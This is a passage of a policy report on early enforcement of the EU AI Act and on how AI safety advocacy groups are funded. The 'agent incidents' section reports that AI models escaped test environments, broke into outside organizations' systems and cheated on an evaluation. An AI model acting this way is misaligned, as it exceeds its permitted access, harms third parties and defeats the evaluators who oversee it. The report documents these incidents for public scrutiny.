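The Commission planned to give the AI Office five units and eventually more than 140 staff, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. Only some of these staff would work on GPAI models. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

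Torchio and Goodger compared the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees in 2025. The British institute tests models and does research but cannot fine companies, so the two need different mixes of staff. Both have to understand the same models, but the AI Office also needs lawyers who can defend its decisions in court.

Farrell and Emborg reported in 2025 that experts involved in the drafting wanted almost three times as many people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, although staff in other units also work on GPAI supervision. Lawfare adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, so more money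 alone would not quickly solve the problem.

The AI Office has gained some scientific support from a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission chooses the panel's members for their expertise, and they advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities, according to Epthinktank (2026), the blog of Parliament's research service. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model, but it cannot replace full-time staff who read company reports and run tests.

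The office's workload is growing. Since 2 December 2026, it has shared with national authorities the enforcement of the new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Who can bring a case to the AI Office

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Office's powers to request technical documentation for GPAI models, evaluate the models, order corrective steps and impose fines. The Office opened three reporting channels to help it find problems, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) sets out the rules for them.

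| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organization, under their own name | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not providers' duties for GPAI models |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, anonymously if they wish | GPAI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on another company's model | Suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 |

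The firm selling hiring software could therefore complain that a model provider had withheld information about the model's limitations. A rights group that suspected that the model discriminated on a large scale could not use the complaints tool to report a breach of the provider's GPAI duties. It could still write to the AI Office, publish its evidence or persuade an insider to come forward.

### The first information requests

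The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents model providers and had followed their dealings with the office closely, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor models already on the market, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

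According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This is confusing because, according to Mondaq, a company may leave a "simple" request about an AI system unanswered, whereas the requests about GPAI models are legally binding. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

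Lawfare had raised the question of whether the office would use information requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. The office sent requests to more than 30 companies in the first month, which suggests routine use, at least for paperwork. Doubts about the office's capacity remain, because checking whether a training summary exists takes far less expertise than judging a company's tests for cyberattacks.

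### The agent incidents

Incidents during the summer were a harder test. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. On 30 July Anthropic reported a similar failure. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error had left Anthropic's security tests connected to the internet, and three Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations.

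Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an October report by Euronews, links the AI Office's requests to these two cases. It adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to them. The Act may not apply because it mainly regulates models on the EU market, and the agents acted during the companies' own tests. But Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development, which gives the Commission a reasonable argument that the Act does apply.

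The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August requests, and that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The office asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk reports that it also asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

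Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents is not enough, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. This supports the November letter's demand for independent means of verification.

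Virkkunen also said that the AI Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, but that duty comes from the code, which does not bind companies that have not signed it, such as Meta.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation of a GPAI provider under the Act, although Virkkunen said investigations were a possible next step. Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office cannot enforce the rules. The Office has shown that it can get answers from companies, but it has not yet shown that it can check whether they are true.

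### Seats, contracts and criticism

Some people from the policy groups now advise the regulator. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair of the Scientific Panel and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës has served as executive director of The Future Society, which helped shape the debate and proposed computation-based tiers in 2023. His role links that group to the panel, which can warn the AI Office about particular models, but panel members sit as individual experts and do not represent their organizations.

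The Advisory Forum represents a wider range of interests. The European Commission describes the forum's members as a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, academia, think tanks and civil society. Thirty-five organizations and researchers complained in spring 2026 that the Commission had still not set up the forum seven months after applications closed, and that the forum had therefore missed the debate on the Omnibus. In November its members elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the rights-focused group CDT Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata.

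A contract creates a stronger tie than an advisory seat because it brings income. The think tank CEPS has already worked on the code as an AI Office contractor. The office needs outside help to test models and few organizations are qualified, so a safety-focused group with the right skills could advise on the rules, be paid to help enforce them and publicly assess the results. It might also work for the providers, which need external evaluations under the code.

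Interface's 2025 brief had a close tie to the Commission even without a contract. Prović was an officer at the AI Office, and according to the disclosure at the end, the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. She and Soder still criticized the threshold and questioned whether the office could build enough expertise. But they presented the drafting of the code as a possible model for others and did not mention the workshops reserved for providers, which the watchdogs had criticized in April. Torchio and Goodger, who had no such tie, wrote openly about the Commission's declining transparency. This difference could have arisen without the Commission removing anything, since an official has obvious reasons to avoid criticizing her own office.

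A group that the regulator pays can therefore still criticize it, most easily by saying that it needs more staff or stronger powers. The AI Office has little reason to resent that. A contractor takes a greater risk by saying that the office accepted a poor safety report or treated a company too leniently, and may also be bound by confidentiality. Publishing the contracts and guaranteeing contractors' right to publish their findings would help, but groups without contracts would still have to examine the office's individual decisions.

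## Who pays for the policy groups, and how their means compare with industry's

Private foundations and wealthy individuals, several of whom made their money in technology, provide most of the income that the policy groups disclose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is by far the richest group. Its 2024 revenue was about five times that of the Centre for Future Generations and about ten times The Future Society's 2023 budget. SaferAI does not publish a full list of its donors. It is unclear who funds Interface and Pour Demain, though this is not evidence that either conceals its donors.

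### Donors and amounts

Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $665.8 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles data on AI organizations. In 2024 FLI had revenue of $21.3 million and spent $17.4 million. At that rate of spending, Buterin's gift would last 38 years, although FLI also gives money away, including through a $25 million grant program in 2021. Its other backers have included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, according to NEWS.am's summary of Politico's 2022 article.

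FLI funds The Future Society, which declared its largest contributions for 2023 in the EU Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the entry.

| Contributor to The Future Society, 2023 | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
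| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

These five contributors account for 96% of a budget of €1,990,992. Not all of them are the original donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for instance, distributes money on behalf of many people. The Future Society also sells sponsorships for its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, to foundations, law firms, companies and others. Each sponsorship equals about 1% of its budget, and together they bring in 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue.

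The Centre for Future Generations names its donors but does not say how much each gives. According to its *Funding principles*, the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation cover the Centre's basic costs for the first five years, and the Powoki Foundation also gives general support. Dreamery is the foundation of Steven Schuurman, the technology entrepreneur who launched the Centre with Laurens de Groot in 2021 and chairs its board.

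Other donors pay for particular programs. They include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a climate fund and ARIA, a British government research agency. The Centre accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, which still allows smaller public grants such as ARIA's.

The Centre for Future Generations' accounts show rapid growth. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Standard form publication requirement*, and those for 2023 come from the previous year's form (Centre for Future Generations, 2024).

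| Year | Income | Spending | Of which lobbying and advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | €0.42 million |
| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | €0.61 million |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | €0.94 million |

The Centre spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025 its continuity reserve was €464,976, less than one month's spending, so the Centre depends on its donors renewing their support. It listed €4.77 million, two-thirds of its 2025 spending, under "Gifts" without naming the recipients, which could be other organizations or another part of the Centre itself.

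SaferAI is the least open of the four groups about its donors. According to Manifund, a platform through which individual grantmakers distribute money, SaferAI has several institutional and private funders "from the wider AI safety space" but cannot name them all publicly. One grantmaker, Adam Gleave, gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. At the time, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, drew no salary and lived on other grants. The secrecy matters more in SaferAI's case because it publishes ratings of AI companies, and outsiders cannot check whether any of its donors has a stake in one of them.

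### What the Transparency Register records

Organizations that lobby the EU themselves enter their aims, the laws they track, their staff and their finances in the Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run LobbyFacts, a website that republishes this data and keeps older entries that the official site no longer shows.

In the register, companies and others that represent commercial interests report what they spend on lobbying the EU. Since September 2021, organizations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to do so, and report their whole budget instead. The Future Society's €1.99 million therefore covers everything it did worldwide in 2023, including work unrelated to the EU. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, calls side-by-side comparisons of the two kinds of organization "factually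 misleading". Transparency International wants all organizations to follow the same rules.

FLI reports its spending on EU advocacy separately, although the rules do not require it to. In a note to its register entry, which Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) checked, FLI put this spending at €446,619 for 2024, including staff salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. That was about 3% of its worldwide spending that year. FLI declared six people doing this work, equal to 3.25 full-time posts. None of them had a European Parliament pass when the website checked.

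Secondary sources are less reliable than the entry itself. A headline on the same website gives FLI's figure in dollars instead of euros, and the site's general profile of FLI lists lobbying spending of $360,000 without explaining the difference.

FLI also lobbies in Germany, whose government nearly blocked binding rules for foundation models in 2023. FLI has been in the German parliament's lobby register since January 2022 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

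Staff figures in the EU register are estimates. The Future Society declared two full-time posts by adding up the working time of four people, one at 75%, two at 50% and one at 25%. It counted research and interviews about EU rules as well as advice to officials. Another organization might count only the hours its staff spent in meetings and declare a much lower number for the same work.

The self-declared figures can also be inconsistent. The Future Society's five main contributions and its conference sponsorships add up to more than 100% of its budget. Some of the contributions may include sponsorship, or the percentages may be for a different year.

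LobbyFacts adds warnings to entries that look implausible, but these are not an audit. Its card *Hering Schuppener Consulting Corporate Affairs & Public Strategies GmbH (HSCA)* concerns a consultancy that declared between €900,000 and €999,999 for 2019. LobbyFacts warns both that this amount is extraordinarily high and that the consultancy's costs are unlikely to be below €10,000, which is irrelevant to a firm that declared at least 90 times as much. The warnings seem to come from general rules, so readers still have to judge each entry.

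Records of meetings are also incomplete. For the Commission, LobbyFacts lists only meetings with commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general (the most senior officials), so conversations with the staff who draft laws do not appear. It lists seven meetings for The Future Society, but there were probably six, because two entries have the same date, official and subject.

Members of the European Parliament also publish their meetings, but not everyone they meet is in the register. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026) counts 199 declared meetings by Benifei between July 2024 and June 2026, 70% of them with a registered counterpart. For his Irish colleague Michael McNamara, the share is 49% of 187 meetings, according to MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026). Members also meet citizens and public officials, so an unregistered counterpart is not necessarily a hidden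 lobbyist.

### The link to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Some consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Broi (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism* that the movement can now direct money and influence research agendas in some fields. The journal that published the article describes the movement as "extremely heterogeneous", so a link to it reveals little about what an organization believes.

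Critics of the policy groups' funding most often name Open Philanthropy. It now calls itself Coefficient Giving, as Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) confirms. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it the biggest funder of AI safety "by far". Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

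Coefficient Giving is not among the donors named above for FLI, The Future Society or the Centre for Future Generations, but it could have supported one of them in another year or through an intermediary such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The same applies to other large funders in the field, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose among organizations and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

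The strength of the link to the movement itself varies from group to group.

- **FLI.** Politico reported in 2022 that FLI had ties to effective altruism. But FLI has large donors of its own and does not depend on the movement's main funder.
- **The Future Society.** Its documented link is indirect and runs through FLI's contribution. The McGovern Foundation and the conference sponsors give it other sources of income.
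- **SaferAI.** Its funders come from the AI safety field, where effective altruist donors are prominent. Some of them probably belong to the movement, but nobody can confirm this while the list is private.
- **Centre for Future Generations.** One of its program donors is Giving What We Can, which belongs to the movement and asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The Centre's basic funding comes from Schuurman and Tanka, and it also works on climate and neurotechnology.
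- **Interface and Pour Demain.** No link is documented. The two groups' interest in risks from advanced AI does not establish one, because many scientists with no connection to the movement share it.

### Press scrutiny in Brussels and Washington

Politico's 2022 article described Musk's support as a problem for FLI because he had just bought Twitter, and his mass layoffs there had attracted regulators' attention. NEWS.am's summary of the article gives no example of Musk or another donor deciding what FLI asked for in the AI Act.

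Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It set aside nearly $3 million for this in 2022 and sent the money through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Some fellows worked for senators who were writing AI laws. Horizon's director said the program did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk.

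None of the six European groups has a documented scheme of this kind. But Open Philanthropy's money did reach the debate in Brussels through American research institutes. It gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million a month later for biosecurity. RAND took part in drafting the code of practice, and the code's security commitment draws on its report. CSET, which explained the code to an American audience, at the time depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, with grants of $55 million and $42 million. These grants do not show that the funder had a say in the code. RAND said its rules prevented donors from influencing its findings, and CSET said it chose its own projects and recommendations.

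In 2026 the debate moved to enforcement. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* presented effective altruism as one of the camps competing over which risks regulators should prioritize. Because the AI Office is short of staff, work on a provider's tests for biological-weapon risks leaves officials less time for work on discrimination.

### Do donors choose the risks?

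Critics object that rich donors, rather than voters, decide which dangers get attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative threats would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and weakened privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress focuses on technology only briefly, so a law on the wrong problem might use up the only chance to legislate.

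Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees do not share its concern about catastrophes. This answers the charge that it gives orders, but a donor can also influence a debate by choosing whom to fund. If it supports researchers who already worry about biological weapons, they can hire more staff, publish more papers and attend more meetings than researchers who worry about biased hiring software. The debate will then shift towards the donor's interests even if every researcher is sincere and independent.

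FLI paid for nearly a fifth of The Future Society's budget in 2023, yet that year the two gave the trilogue negotiators opposite advice on tiers. This is a rare test of the narrower charge, and on that question the donor did not determine the recipient's position. The case is weaker evidence about whether funding affects the choice of subject, since both groups worked on the most capable models.

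The final code fits the critics' fear, since its mandatory risks do not include discrimination. But companies had also wanted discrimination left out, and The Future Society and Pour Demain had publicly opposed the omission. Donors' priorities may help explain why the chairs had so much research on catastrophic risks to draw on, but they do not by themselves explain the list of mandatory risks.

### Ties to AI companies

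The second dispute is about conflicts of interest. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Raji argued that a licensing system for advanced AI, which some of the network's experts supported, would protect these companies because only large firms could get a licence.

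Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the 2017 grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies and favor smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems.

Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on how a law is written. The AI Act comes closer to Levine's description, because its heaviest duties apply only above a computation threshold that few companies cross. Raji's warning fits FLI's own proposals better, because in 2022 and 2023 FLI wanted outside checks on every general-purpose system, including those made by start-ups. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports a similar criticism, that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would make it harder for start-ups to compete with large technology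 companies.

Supporters of the policy groups point out that Google and Microsoft opposed FLI's proposals in 2022, which is good evidence that FLI was not working for them. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because Microsoft asked for a computation threshold in 2023, as The Future Society did. A policy group and a company can want the same rule for different reasons, so their agreement does not prove that one is paying or using the other.

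Groups on both sides of the debate take company money. EDRi, the digital rights network, allows corporate donations to make up as much as 30% of its yearly budget and caps each donor at 7.5% of the previous year's income. Published limits like these let outsiders judge how dependent an organization could become on one company.

### Competition with rights-focused groups

Rights-focused groups also rely on foundations, though mostly different ones. EDRi's supporters in 2025 included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Stiftung Mercator. Several foundations also pool money in the European AI & Society Fund. They present their aim as social justice, democracy and human rights in the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund supported 60 organizations and 14 fellows in 27 countries in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

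The €10 million pledge is about half of FLI's 2024 revenue, and the fund divides its money among many organizations. The comparison is rough, because FLI works worldwide and rights groups have other income. A small group that receives a share may have only one person working on AI policy, who must cover policing, migration and welfare as well as the code.

The two sides compete for officials' time and for space in the text, but not necessarily for grants. A foundation that gives to migrants' rights groups would not necessarily have paid for research on cyberattacks, or the other way round. A RAND spokesman argued that researchers can discuss catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. That is true of research, but the chairs had to choose which risks to make mandatory.

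### Industry's budgets, staff and meetings

The technology industry spends far more on lobbying than the policy groups do. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the register entries of more than 700 companies and associations in the digital sector. Together these declared about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, and the equivalent of about 890 full-time lobbyists. Meta alone declared about €10 million, more than 20 times FLI's spending on EU advocacy.

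These totals share the register's weaknesses because companies report the figures themselves. They also cover every EU law that concerns the industry, including those on competition, online advertising and children's safety, so only part of the money went on the AI Act. FLI and The Future Society could concentrate their five or so full-time posts on a few articles of one law. On those articles, the difference in staff was smaller than the totals suggest, though industry still had many more people available.

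A company's own entry can also understate its reach. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* summarizes reports in which SOMO, a Dutch research organization, says that large technology companies also work through trade associations, law firms and think tanks. If Google pays an association that opposes a clause, the association's lobbying appears in a separate entry. FLI hires a consultancy too, but included the fees in its own figure.

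Industry also gets more meetings. CAIDP Europe's *About us* counts 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had twelve, and academics or research institutes had one. Industry's share was 87%, compared with the 56% that Schyns found in the European Parliament for the period up to January 2023. On these figures, outside groups have a harder time being heard at the Commission than in the Parliament, although the two counts cover different periods and may classify organizations differently.

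The Future Society had comparatively good access. It met members of commissioners' private offices three times about the AI Act in October and November 2023, while negotiators in the trilogues were deciding on tiers. If CAIDP Europe counted it as civil society, it had a quarter of all civil society meetings that year. Smaller groups also meet members of Parliament. MP of the Week lists SaferAI and Pour Demain among the organizations that one member met, alongside Meta, Netflix and Qualcomm.

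Experienced staff and advisers make up for some of the difference in money. Before joining Pour Demain, Jimmy Farrell worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee, according to his profile on the OECD's AI website. SaferAI's advisers include Cornelia Kutterer, who used to direct Microsoft's relations with EU governments. People with this background know which official is responsible for a clause and when a proposal will come too late. Large companies can afford to hire more of them.

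A large budget also does not guarantee results. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that the Digital Omnibus resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to comment. Yet the Omnibus did not change the dates for the rules on GPAI models, which affect the three companies directly.
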